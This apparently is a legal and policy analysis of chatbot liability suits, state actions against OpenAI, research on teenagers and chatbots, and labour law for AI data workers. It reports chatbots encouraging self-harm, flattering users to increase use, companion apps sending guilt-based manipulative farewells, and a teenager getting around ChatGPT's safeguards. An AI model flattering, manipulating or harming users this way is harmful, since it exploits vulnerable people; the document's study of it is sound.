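The first important case tested free speech instead. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of sexualised conversations on Character.AI with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the company had failed to prevent an inappropriate relationship that drew her son away from his family, and had not responded adequately when he talked about harming himself (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*).

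Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects its users' right to receive what the chatbot writes. The motion did not rely on Section 230. In May 2025 federal trial judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue. She accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about its design features, which matters because strict liability for defects covers products and not services.

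Part of her reasoning came from *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a platform that leaves moderation to an AI tool is expressing anything. The opposing argument is that the First Amendment also protects readers, whoever or whatever wrote the text, and that developers shape a model's answers through training much as editors shape a newspaper. No appeals court has ruled on this question for chatbots.

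Even if courts decide that a chatbot's output is speech, developers may still lose some cases. In 2019 Massachusetts' highest court upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had urged her boyfriend by text message to kill himself, and rejected her free-speech defence. A developer would reply that Carter intended her boyfriend's death, whereas a model has no intentions. But a civil plaintiff usually has to prove only carelessness, and could use what the company knew as evidence.

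The case ended before a jury could consider any of this. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms, according to the Associated Press' *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). By then, Character.AI had barred teenagers from talking to its chatbots. The settlement established no facts, and although lawyers can cite Conway's ruling as persuasive authority, no other court has to follow it.

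### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods and "pulled Adam deeper into a dark and hopeless place", the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. They are claiming strict liability and negligence for defective design and failure to warn, wrongful death, and a breach of California's Unfair Competition Law, according to MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety*. OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, it argued that Adam had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, had got around its safeguards, and had received more than 100 suggestions to seek help.

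*Raine* has no verdict yet. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including *Raine*, so that one judge can handle the questions they share. Judges did much the same with the social media cases before KGM's trial. Lawyers filed four more suits in San Francisco on 14 October and expect them to join the coordinated cases.

OpenAI is contesting whether a chatbot is a product, a question Conway decided against Character.AI. In the coordinated cases it has called ChatGPT a "software based service". According to Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, it also asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime. National Law Review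 probably overstates the point when it expects this classification to decide the cases if a court accepts it, because a company can also provide a service negligently, and the Raines' consumer law claim does not require a product.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general have avoided the question of whether a chatbot is a product by relying mainly on consumer law. On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Seven of the attorneys general are Republicans, and Arizona's Kris Mayes is a Democrat. The eight states share lawyers, and large passages of their complaints are identical, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true.

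The states mainly claim that OpenAI told the public, and especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They say that it has encouraged suicide and violence, reinforced delusions and given dangerous medical advice. They also allege that OpenAI made the chatbot flatter users and act like a person with feelings to increase use, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. Arizona relies on its Consumer Fraud Act. According to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*, Nebraska also invokes a state law on age-appropriate design, and Montana a privacy law. The states also claim a public nuisance, as New Mexico did against Meta.

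The remedies they seek vary from state to state:

- civil penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI allegedly made from young users who were harmed
- orders to disclose ChatGPT's risks and stop describing it as safe
- changes to how ChatGPT deals with young users
- deletion of data that some states say OpenAI collected unlawfully from minors
- in Arkansas, a halt to testing of advanced models until OpenAI has adequate safeguards
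- a ban on developing models that can improve themselves, unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading, age-specific protections" that many rival products lack, including parental controls and break reminders (McLaughlin, 2026, *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice*). It also said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies.

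The deception claim closely resembles the one New Mexico's jury upheld against Meta without having to decide what causes depression. It applies well to AI developers, who make many public statements about safety. But courts often treat vague boasts as sales talk, so a promise to put safety first may support the claim less well than a specific statement would. The states have some specific statements to rely on, such as OpenAI's rating of its app as suitable from the age of 12 or 13 and its unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research.

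The nuisance claim will be harder to prove against chatbot developers. Biedscheid could use a statistical estimate of how many young New Mexicans had been harmed by social media, but nobody has produced an equivalent figure for chatbots.

Florida had sued first, in June 2026, and also named Altman as a defendant. It asked the court to find that OpenAI had breached a duty of care to Floridians, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Texas sued under its deceptive-practices law later in October. Many of these claims will go before separate state judges who may disagree, whereas a single federal judge handled most of the states' claims against Meta.

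### Consumer law and self-improving models

The demand about self-improving models has no equivalent in the Meta cases. Consumer law normally deals with what a company sells and what it tells buyers. A model that helps build its successor inside OpenAI may never reach a consumer, and the feared harm, loss of control over AI, would affect people who have never used ChatGPT. A judge who found that OpenAI had lied about safety could easily order it to stop lying, but forbidding a kind of research would go much further.

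Public nuisance is a better fit because it protects the public, not only customers. But Biedscheid would not make Meta pay for harm that did not yet exist. Courts can stop a threatened nuisance before it happens, but they usually want proof that harm is very likely, and experts disagree about the risk from self-improving AI.

The order would also be hard to apply. There is no agreed test of whether a model is aligned, so a judge would have to either accept OpenAI's own evidence or keep the ban in force indefinitely. The states would be asking a county court for something like drug approval, with the burden of proof on the developer but no FDA to judge the evidence. The order would also bind only OpenAI while its rivals continued, as a ban on Meta's endless feed would have bound only Meta. The waiting period that Dario Amodei proposed addresses the same danger and would be easier to enforce,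 because it sets a length of time and would cover every frontier developer.

Florida went further in September and asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026).

California's suit has firmer ground because OpenAI admits that the event behind it took place. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face, which he called "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He too relies on public nuisance and California's law against unfair and fraudulent business practices. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from them. OpenAI answered that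 Bonta had singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Kris Kobach, the Kansas attorney general, said that the states would not "hold our breath" for federal legislation. They are using laws designed to respond to past harm to try to prevent future harm, because no statute gives them a better tool. If the demand succeeded, a judge would be setting frontier AI policy on the basis of a consumer complaint. The claims about teenagers can continue even if the demand fails.

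### What researchers know about teenagers and chatbots

The evidence on chatbots is thinner than the evidence on social media, and most of it concerns adults. The best figures on teenagers cover only usage. In a Pew Research Center survey published in December 2025, 64 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they used chatbots, about 30 percent used them daily, and 16 percent used them several times a day or almost constantly. ChatGPT was by far the most popular, used by 59 percent. About a third of teenagers did not use chatbots, which gives researchers a comparison group that they lack for social media. But users and non-users also differ in other ways, so differences in their outcomes may not be due to chatbots.

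The most relevant experiment is a randomized trial that the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran in 2025. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues recruited 981 adults and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The voices seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence at first, but the advantage faded among people who used them heavily. Across all groups, people who spent longer with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people by the end.

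That last result received the most attention, but it is the one the randomization does not support, because participants chose how long to talk and lonely people may talk longer. The trial included no teenagers. It also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one is worse than not using one.

Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied how companion apps hold people's attention. They examined 1,200 farewells from users and found that the apps answered more than a third of them with manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt. In experiments with 3,300 adults, messages like these increased people's engagement after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. This is the closest thing yet to evidence that chatbots have an equivalent of social media's endless feed, and companies could remove this feature.

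Flattery is more widespread. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models approved of users' conduct about 50 percent more often than other people did. People who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, but they trusted the model more and wanted to use it again. This supports the states' theory that flattery increases use, although the study measured harm to relationships, not suicide.

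In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues from Anthropic and the University of Toronto studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, values or actions. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Both figures come from developers, neither is about teenagers, and OpenAI's does not show that ChatGPT caused or worsened anyone's distress. But given these figures, a developer would find it hard to argue that such conversations were unforeseeable, the ground on which the Buffalo plaintiffs lost.

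Nobody can yet tell from this evidence whether chatbots worsen teenagers' mental health on average. The case for protection rests on individual transcripts and on mechanisms seen in adults. That may be enough for a negligence suit, which concerns one person, and for rules that would do little harm if the fear proves exaggerated.

### Chatbot laws and ChatGPT for Teens

Legislators moved before the research did. California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was among the first laws written for companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. It does not cover customer-service bots. Operators have to:

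- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise
- maintain and publish a procedure for handling suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct
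- from July 2027, report each year on their crisis referrals to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Many privacy laws instead leave enforcement to the state.

The law has weaknesses already seen with platforms. Its duties to minors, like those in the federal children's privacy law, apply only when the operator knows a user is a minor, so a company may escape them by not asking. The three-hour reminder resembles Instagram's unpopular "Take a Break", although operators must turn it on by default. The duty to report crisis referrals is the most useful part for researchers, who would otherwise depend on figures the companies choose to release.

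Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243. It would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom feared that this would amount to a ban, because no developer could rule out every harmful answer. New York and Utah had also passed chatbot laws, as ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* noted in December 2025. New York requires companion chatbots to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users of every age that the chatbot is not human. Utah's law restricts how mental-health chatbots may use advertising and users' data.

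OpenAI has gone further than SB 243 in some respects. In September 2025, a month after the Raines sued, the company introduced parental controls that let parents set quiet hours and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. In August 2026 it released ChatGPT for Teens, which applies default safeguards to users under 18 and lets teenagers delete their chats and decide whether OpenAI may train on them.

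According to OpenAI, 90 percent of teenagers use ChatGPT only for learning, building skills or productivity, and half of those who use it for conversation take a break when reminded. If that is right, its reminders work much better than Instagram's did. But OpenAI chose the measure and holds the data, and the lawsuits concern the minority who use ChatGPT for conversation. Fox 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud* reports that Arizona's complaint also alleges that anyone can use ChatGPT without verifying their age. If so, default safeguards would miss any teenager the system takes for an adult.

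### Which of Meta's terms would work on a chatbot

Meta's settlement includes more protections than any chatbot law, and about two-thirds of them would make sense for ChatGPT or a companion app.

| Meta's term for under-18s | On a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Two-hour daily limit | Works, with an exception for a teenager in crisis |
| Block from midnight to 6 a.m. | Works, with the same exception |
| Interruption after 15 minutes | Works, and comes far sooner than California's three hours |
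| No notifications at night or in school | Works, mainly for companion apps that message users first |
| Error limits for age checks | Works |
| Independent auditor | Works if the auditor can examine chats without exposing the users |
| Answers to 90 percent of reports within six hours | Works poorly |
| Optional feed without personalization | No feed; the nearest equivalent is turning off the chatbot's memory |
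| Hidden like counts, no cosmetic-surgery filters | Nothing to apply them to |

A time limit may do more good on a chatbot than on social media. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so a limit that ends the session and starts a fresh one could restore them. Meta's limits exempt private messages, the closest thing on Instagram to a chat with an AI, so legislators would have to drop that exemption for a rule to cover chatbots. But the limit could then cut off a suicidal teenager in the middle of a conversation, so the chatbot should connect that user to a crisis line first.

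The age checks are the term most worth copying. Within a year, Meta's system must mistake no more than 3 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults, according to The Korea Times' *What could change for US teens on Instagram and Facebook* (2026). An account not verified after 14 days becomes a teenager's account, whatever age its owner gave. This default reverses the incentive in SB 243, because a company gains nothing by not knowing a user's age. It also means some adults will have to prove their age to discuss their health or politics in private.

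User reports protect teenagers less on a chatbot than on Instagram. Someone who receives a threatening message on Instagram knows that it is unwelcome, but a teenager who trusts a chatbot may welcome harmful advice from it. Nobody else is in the conversation to object, so the developer has to detect the danger itself.

The main complaint against chatbots is about what they tell children, and none of Meta's terms covers that. Arturo Béjar's criticism that two hours a day of something harmful is still harmful applies even more to chatbots. Similar terms for chatbots would need a standard for their answers. For example, an auditor could play a distressed teenager in long conversations with the model and publish how often it encouraged self-harm or discouraged the teenager from telling a parent. A developer could accept such a standard in a settlement, and a New Mexico judge has already ordered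 some limits on Meta's chatbots. It is less certain that a legislature could impose one. According to Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, some critics think even Meta's terms would fail constitutional review if a law or a court had required them. A limit on what a chatbot may write is closer to a limit on speech than a nighttime limit is, although Conway left open whether a chatbot's output is speech.

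## Do the labour precedents reach the people who train AI?

Chatbots learn to steer suicidal teenagers towards help partly from examples that data workers have read and labelled, including the kind of conversation that legislators want to keep from children. These workers do roughly the same job for AI developers as content moderators do for Facebook, and are sometimes employed by the same contractors. Moderators, drivers and warehouse staff have won settlements, rulings and statutes against platforms, and some data workers are now making the same arguments.

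### What data workers do and earn

Some data workers tag objects in photographs. Others write sample answers or mark the better of two chatbot replies, and developers then train the model to produce more replies like the preferred ones. A smaller group reads violent or sexual text so that developers can build filters for it.

AI developers usually pay a vendor instead of hiring the people who train their models. Some vendors employ staff in an office with shifts and supervisors, as Sama does in Nairobi. Others run a website where contractors pick up tasks at home, as Scale AI does with Outlier. Sometimes a staffing agency comes between the vendor and the worker. Gig-work laws best fit the contractors who work through websites, while the moderators who sued worked in offices.

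The best-known account of this work dates from January 2023, when Time magazine reported that Sama's staff in Kenya had taken home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech for OpenAI. OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Workers told Time that they read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama disputed this, saying that the number was about 70, that the top wage was $3.74 an hour after tax, and that the $12.50 also covered its buildings, managers and other costs. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and counselling. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early. The project employed only about three dozen labellers, so it cannot show what the industry pays today, but it shows how a chain of contractors lets each company assign responsibility to another.

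In a newer survey, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), the Communications Workers of America, a union, and the advocacy group TechEquity questioned 160 American data workers. Median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year, and a quarter relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30 percent earned anything while they waited. The sample is small, and a union that wants to organise these workers may hear most from the dissatisfied, so the survey is better evidence that unpaid waiting exists than of how common it is.

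### Who counts as an employee

Uber drivers have faced the same problem with waiting time. Uber told British courts that it only supplied technology and took bookings for self-employed drivers. The UK Supreme Court ruled in *Uber BV and others (Appellants) v Aslam and others (Respondents)* (2021) that it was wrong in principle to start from the written contract, because employment law exists to protect people who have little say over their terms. The judges instead relied on five facts about how much Uber controlled the work, most of which have a close parallel on a data-work website.

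| Uber's control over drivers | A typical data-work website |
|---|---|
| Uber set the fare | The vendor sets the price of each task |
| Uber imposed the contract terms | The vendor imposes them too |
| Uber logged drivers off for ten minutes if they declined too many trips | Varies, since many sites let people skip tasks |
| Uber warned and then dropped drivers with low ratings | The vendor removes people whose accuracy scores fall |
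| Uber stopped drivers from building a relationship with passengers | The vendor often hides which developer is the client |

The drivers became "workers", a British category between employee and self-employed that comes with the minimum wage and paid leave. Their working time included any period when they were logged in, within their licensed area, and ready to accept trips. A data worker in Britain could use both findings, though the one about working time would be harder to apply to someone with three vendors' websites open at once. The drivers won at a tribunal in 2016 but waited more than four years for this result.

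California went further and then partly retreated. Under AB 5, which took effect in 2020, a company that wants to treat someone as a contractor has to prove that the person works free of its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade of the same kind. A vendor that sells labelled data would struggle to show that labelling is outside its usual business. Ride-hailing companies had the same difficulty, so Uber and Lyft financed Proposition 22, which voters approved in November 2020. Under Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 7451*, a driver is a contractor if the company meets four conditions:

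- it does not set the driver's hours
- it does not make the driver accept particular trips
- it lets the driver work for rival apps, except during a trip
- it lets the driver take any other lawful job.

In return, drivers received some guarantees, including an earnings floor of 120 percent of the minimum wage for time spent on trips but not time spent waiting. In July 2024 California's Supreme Court held that the measure did not conflict with the workers' compensation provision of the state constitution, but it left another challenge undecided, according to At the Lectern's *Supreme Court rejects a challenge to Prop. 22, defers judgment on another* (2024). The state passed a separate law on labour relations for ride-hailing drivers in 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1340* (2025).

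Proposition 22 does not apply to data workers because, according to a California Senate summary, it covers only people who drive passengers or make deliveries. A Californian who rates chatbot answers therefore has a better claim to be an employee than one who drives for Uber. In December 2024 and January 2025, former contractors sued Scale AI, alleging that it had misclassified and underpaid them, and in May 2025 others brought a similar class action against Surge AI. The companies dispute the claims. If the workers win, vendors could seek an exemption of their own, as Uber did, but they would probably find it harder to persuade voters that a service people use every day was at risk.

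The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) covers all platform work. Once a court or labour authority finds facts that indicate direction and control, it must presume an employment relationship, and the platform has to prove otherwise. National law still defines what counts as control. The directive's recitals, its explanatory preamble, give websites that split work into small online tasks, "such as tagging", as a possible example of platform work. Because the directive defines platform work by how a company organises it, a law that legislators debated mostly in terms of couriers can apply to an occupation few of them had in mind. Proposition 22 names one occupation, so it does not extend to others in this way.

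A directive takes full effect only through national laws, and most governments were late with them. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian report citing EUobserver, lists only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia as having met the deadline of 2 December 2026. Days earlier, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reported that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft law. Employers' groups have asked the European Commission to rewrite parts of the directive, and some governments may be waiting for its decision. The Commission can take late governments to court. The Commission estimates that companies wrongly treat about one in five of the EU's platform workers as self-employed.

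### When software is the manager

Employment status determines whether someone gets a minimum wage, but a data worker may care as much about software that scores her answers and closes her account. The EU directive's rules on algorithmic management, which means software that assigns, prices, monitors or judges work, mostly protect self-employed people too. They require a platform to:

- tell people which automated systems it uses, and the main factors those systems weigh
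- have a human being make any decision to suspend or close an account
- give written reasons no later than the day such a decision takes effect
- answer a request for review within two weeks, and correct or compensate for a decision that broke the person's rights
- allow workers to contact one another privately.

These duties fit data work at least as well as driving. A driver who loses her account can usually guess that a passenger complained, but a rater whose accuracy score falls may not know who disagreed with her answers or whether she was right.

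The directive bars platforms from using their monitoring systems to process data on a person's emotional or psychological state, a ban that may suit data workers badly. It protects couriers from software that infers their feelings. A counsellor could still ask data workers how they are, but the ban could stop a vendor from using software to detect that a person reading accounts of child abuse is becoming ill.

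California dealt with a narrower problem in AB 701, which took effect in 2022 after complaints about the pace of work in Amazon's warehouses. Large warehouse employers must tell each worker in writing what quotas apply and what happens to anyone who misses them. A quota may not prevent people from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. Workers can ask for 90 days of their own speed data, and if the employer punishes them within 90 days of the request, the law presumes retaliation. In 2024 the state's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give written notice of quotas at two warehouses. Amazon replied that it had no fixed quotas and judged workers against their colleagues.

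AB 701 covers only warehouses, but its method would transfer easily to data work. A target of 200 passages a shift is a quota, and vendors already record each worker's speed. The statute also covers employers who control warehouse staff through an agency, and most developers obtain data workers the same way. Legislators would have to add protection from harmful material, because a worker can take every break and still read too much of it. They would also need to anticipate Amazon's defence, since a vendor can likewise rank raters against one another without setting a target.

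### Content moderators' claims

Moderators were the first to seek compensation for harm caused by the material they reviewed. Selena Scola, who had screened posts for Facebook through a staffing company, sued in California in 2018, saying that the work had given her post-traumatic stress disorder. A contractor's employees usually cannot sue the client for an injury at work, but Scola relied on an exception for clients that keep control over safety and use it carelessly. She argued that Facebook had such control because it decided what moderators saw and supplied the software they used to view it.

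Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement covered about 11,250 people who had worked in four US states, an average of about $4,600 each before lawyers' fees. Each person was to get at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could claim up to $50,000 more. Facebook also agreed to show videos in black and white with the sound off by default, and to require its contractors to offer weekly sessions with a mental health professional.

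No court decided whether Scola's theory was correct, but the theory fits AI developers rather well. Facebook could say that its users had posted the violent videos and that somebody had to look at them. A developer building a filter chooses which passages to send to the vendor and how many it needs, so it would find it harder to deny control over the exposure. Its best reply would be the one OpenAI gave Time, that the vendor set the pace and arranged the counselling.

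A group of Scale AI contractors made a similar claim in January 2025, alleging that the company had them write and assess prompts about suicide, abuse and violence without adequate safeguards. Scale replied that it warned people about upsetting material and let them opt out. These precautions matter legally, but someone with no other income may feel unable to opt out.

Two Kenyan lawsuits test whether workers abroad can sue an American company in their own courts. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator at Sama's Nairobi office, sued Meta and Sama in 2022, and 185 moderators sued in 2023 after Sama stopped doing moderation work and dismissed them. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it was not based in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. A judge in the second case held, at an interim stage, that Meta was their principal employer and Sama its agent. In September 2024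 Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed both cases to go ahead. A psychiatrist who examined 144 of the 185 for the lawsuit found severe or extremely severe PTSD in 81 percent. Those 144 had volunteered and had an interest in the result, so the figure does not show how common PTSD is among moderators in general.

The rulings also led Kenyan legislators to consider a bill in 2024 that would have protected the clients of outsourcing companies from claims by the contractors' employees. A country that competes for outsourced work has reasons to limit the precedents its courts set.

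### A rater in Kenya and a rater in Spain

Suppose an American developer needs people to grade its chatbot's answers. A staffing company signs up one rater in Nairobi and another in Valencia, calls both independent contractors, and pays them by the task. The developer runs the grading website, which assigns the work, times it, compares each grade with other raters' grades, and locks out anyone whose accuracy falls too low.

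The directive applies to platform work performed in the EU, regardless of where the platform is based or which law the contract names. It therefore covers a rater in Valencia but not one in Nairobi, even if both are grading the same answer.

The next step is to identify the platform. Under the directive, a platform provides a service at least partly online and at a customer's request, uses automated monitoring or decisions, and organises people's paid work as a "necessary and essential component" of that service. The developer could argue that its service is a chatbot and that grading is only part of how it makes one. The recitals help the rater because they allow for a platform that is its own customer, but they guide judges without binding them, and the question is new. If the staffing company ran the website and sold finished grades, it would more clearly be the platform and the developer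 only a client.

If a court accepts the developer as the platform, the staffing company is an "intermediary", the directive's term for a company that contracts with both the platform and the worker. The presumption of employment then applies to the relationship between the rater and the developer. Governments must also give people hired through an intermediary the same protection as those hired directly, where appropriate by making both companies liable. Poland's draft does this by applying the presumption to the intermediary as well, according to Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026). Spain's draft, published in July, covers all digital labour platforms and includes agencies that work under the direction of a platform's algorithm, according to Eurofound's *Spain* (2026).

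Spain missed the deadline. Its current presumption of employment for platform work, in the Riders' Law of 2021, covers only delivery services, according to the Spanish law firm Garrigues. The rater in Valencia cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, but under ordinary Spanish law courts already presume employment when someone works for pay within another's organisation and under its direction. Spanish law also forbids companies other than licensed agencies from hiring people merely to lend them out. Workers who are lent unlawfully can choose to become permanent employees of either the company that lent them or the one that borrowed them, so she may already be able to claim a job with the developer.

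The rater in Nairobi would sue in Kenya's employment court. The staffing company is the obvious defendant, and she could cite the Meta rulings to argue for adding the developer. She would have to prove that she was an employee, with no legal presumption to help her. The moderators did not need a presumption because Sama had given them employment contracts. If she won against a developer with no assets in Kenya, she would have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment.

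| Claim | Rater in Kenya | Rater in Spain, once the directive is in Spanish law |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage and paid leave | If she proves employment | Yes, unless the developer disproves employment |
| Software locks her out | Unfair dismissal, if she proves employment | Human decision, written reasons and a review, even if she is self-employed |
| How the software scores her | Access to her own data under Kenya's data protection law | The main factors and their importance, in writing |
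| Illness from harmful material | Negligence claim, on the moderators' model | Workplace safety law, if she is an employee |

The last row shows a gap in the directive. Its health and safety duties protect only people who count as employees, and only against risks from the monitoring and decision systems, such as stress from constant scoring. They don't cover the risk of reading a passage about child abuse, because that risk comes from the material itself. General EU safety law covers it, but only for employees, so a self-employed rater in Spain might have to rely on negligence law, much as a Kenyan one would.

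### What the labour conference decided in June 2026

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions vote, has since adopted rules that could cover the rater in Nairobi. On 12 June 2026 its annual conference passed Convention No. 193 on platform work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. The US and New Zealand governments voted against it, and Britain and India abstained, according to National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026). A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, which must then implement it through their own laws.

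The convention's definitions cover online work, whether or not the worker is an employee. People Matters reported that Amanda Brown, who led the workers' side in the negotiations, named people who label AI training data among those covered. If Kenya ratified the convention, it would cover the rater's work in Nairobi even though the developer's home country had voted against it. Kenya would have to decide how to divide responsibility between platforms and intermediaries, a question on which Sama, OpenAI and Meta have each pointed to others as responsible.

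The convention is weaker than the EU directive on employment status. It has no presumption of employment, according to Mondaq's *ILO Adopts Global Standard On Platform Work*, and requires only that governments ensure workers are classified correctly, based mainly on the facts of the work. It is broader on safety because it entitles all platform workers to protection from work-related illness.

De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, also reads the right to withdraw from danger as covering an online worker exposed to harmful content. That reading is generous, because the right applies to an "imminent and serious danger" to life or health, and the damage from reading abuse usually builds up over months. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor in Toronto, discloses in the paper that he advised the unions during the negotiations. His reading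 of the provisions on review is easier to accept. A worker who loses her account can ask for a review with "appropriate human involvement", and he argues that a second pass by the same software would not count.

Both the convention and the directive define a platform partly by its use of automated systems, a weakness that affects the offices more than the websites. A vendor whose supervisors assign the passages and check the results by hand could fall outside both, leaving its staff to depend on ordinary employment law and the moderators' precedents. But few large vendors can manage without automated monitoring, and Legal 500 warns that the directive may cover many companies outside the gig economy.

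### Pay at the top, and job loss

Some of the people who train AI are well paid. Developers now want people who can judge a legal brief or a diagnosis, and Mercor, a company that recruits them, said in October 2025 that it paid more than $85 an hour on average. The Guardian reported that Google's raters at the contractor GlobalLogic started at $16 an hour that year, or $21 if they had specialist knowledge. A radiologist who spends five hours a week checking a model's answers does not need a minimum wage and may prefer to remain a contractor. She could still benefit from the rules on software, because a vendor can withhold her pay or close her account as abruptly as anyone else's.

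Higher pay does not make the work secure either. In September 2025 Elon Musk's xAI dismissed about 500 generalist data workers and said it would recruit far more specialists. No precedent discussed here would have prevented that. Employment status can bring notice or severance pay. The directive bars companies from dismissing people for using their rights, but not from dismissing them because the work is no longer needed.

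These precedents apply even less to job loss in the wider economy. In the union's survey, about half of the data workers thought that they were training AI to replace other people's jobs. A translator who loses her clients to a chatbot never worked for its developer, so she cannot sue it as her employer, challenge a quota or recover an account. Governments could help her through unemployment insurance, retraining or taxes on AI companies. The design of these policies depends on how many jobs disappear and how quickly, and better conditions for raters would not change either much.

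## Does regulating early work better than regulating late?

The EU's directive on platform work came late for food couriers, who had complained about their pay for years, but fairly early for people who train AI from home. An early rule can prevent more harm, while a late one can draw on better evidence. Two scholars worked out much of the logic of that choice in the early 1980s.

### Collingridge's dilemma

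David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, governments could still change it but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, explains that control gets harder because people and institutions organize themselves around the technology and groups form with an interest in keeping it. By 2020, Uber and Lyft had the money to finance Proposition 22 and riders who depended on them, neither of which they had in 2010.

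The Collingridge dilemma supports waiting as much as acting early, although people often cite it to argue for early rules. The "evidence dilemma" in California's report on frontier AI is a recent version of it. Collingridge himself advised choosing decisions that people can easily reverse and whose mistakes they can quickly find and correct. He warned against projects such as nuclear power and the US space shuttle, whose long lead times and specialised infrastructure made errors expensive.

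Genus and Stirling also point out that officials who know little about a new technology may still avoid big mistakes by studying similar past decisions. This is probably the best theoretical reason to consult the platform record. It applies better to consumer chatbots, which resemble social media in some ways, than to models that can break into computer networks.

### When rules work better than lawsuits

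Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared safety rules with liability, which makes a company pay for harm afterwards. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 1984, named four conditions that determine which works better:

- **Knowledge.** If a company understands its risks better than officials do, liability has the advantage, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the company.
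- **Ability to pay.** A company that could never pay for the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it.
- **Likelihood of a lawsuit.** The same is true if victims are unlikely to sue, perhaps because each loses only a little or cannot trace the cause.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts spend money on a case only after harm, while inspectors cost money every year.

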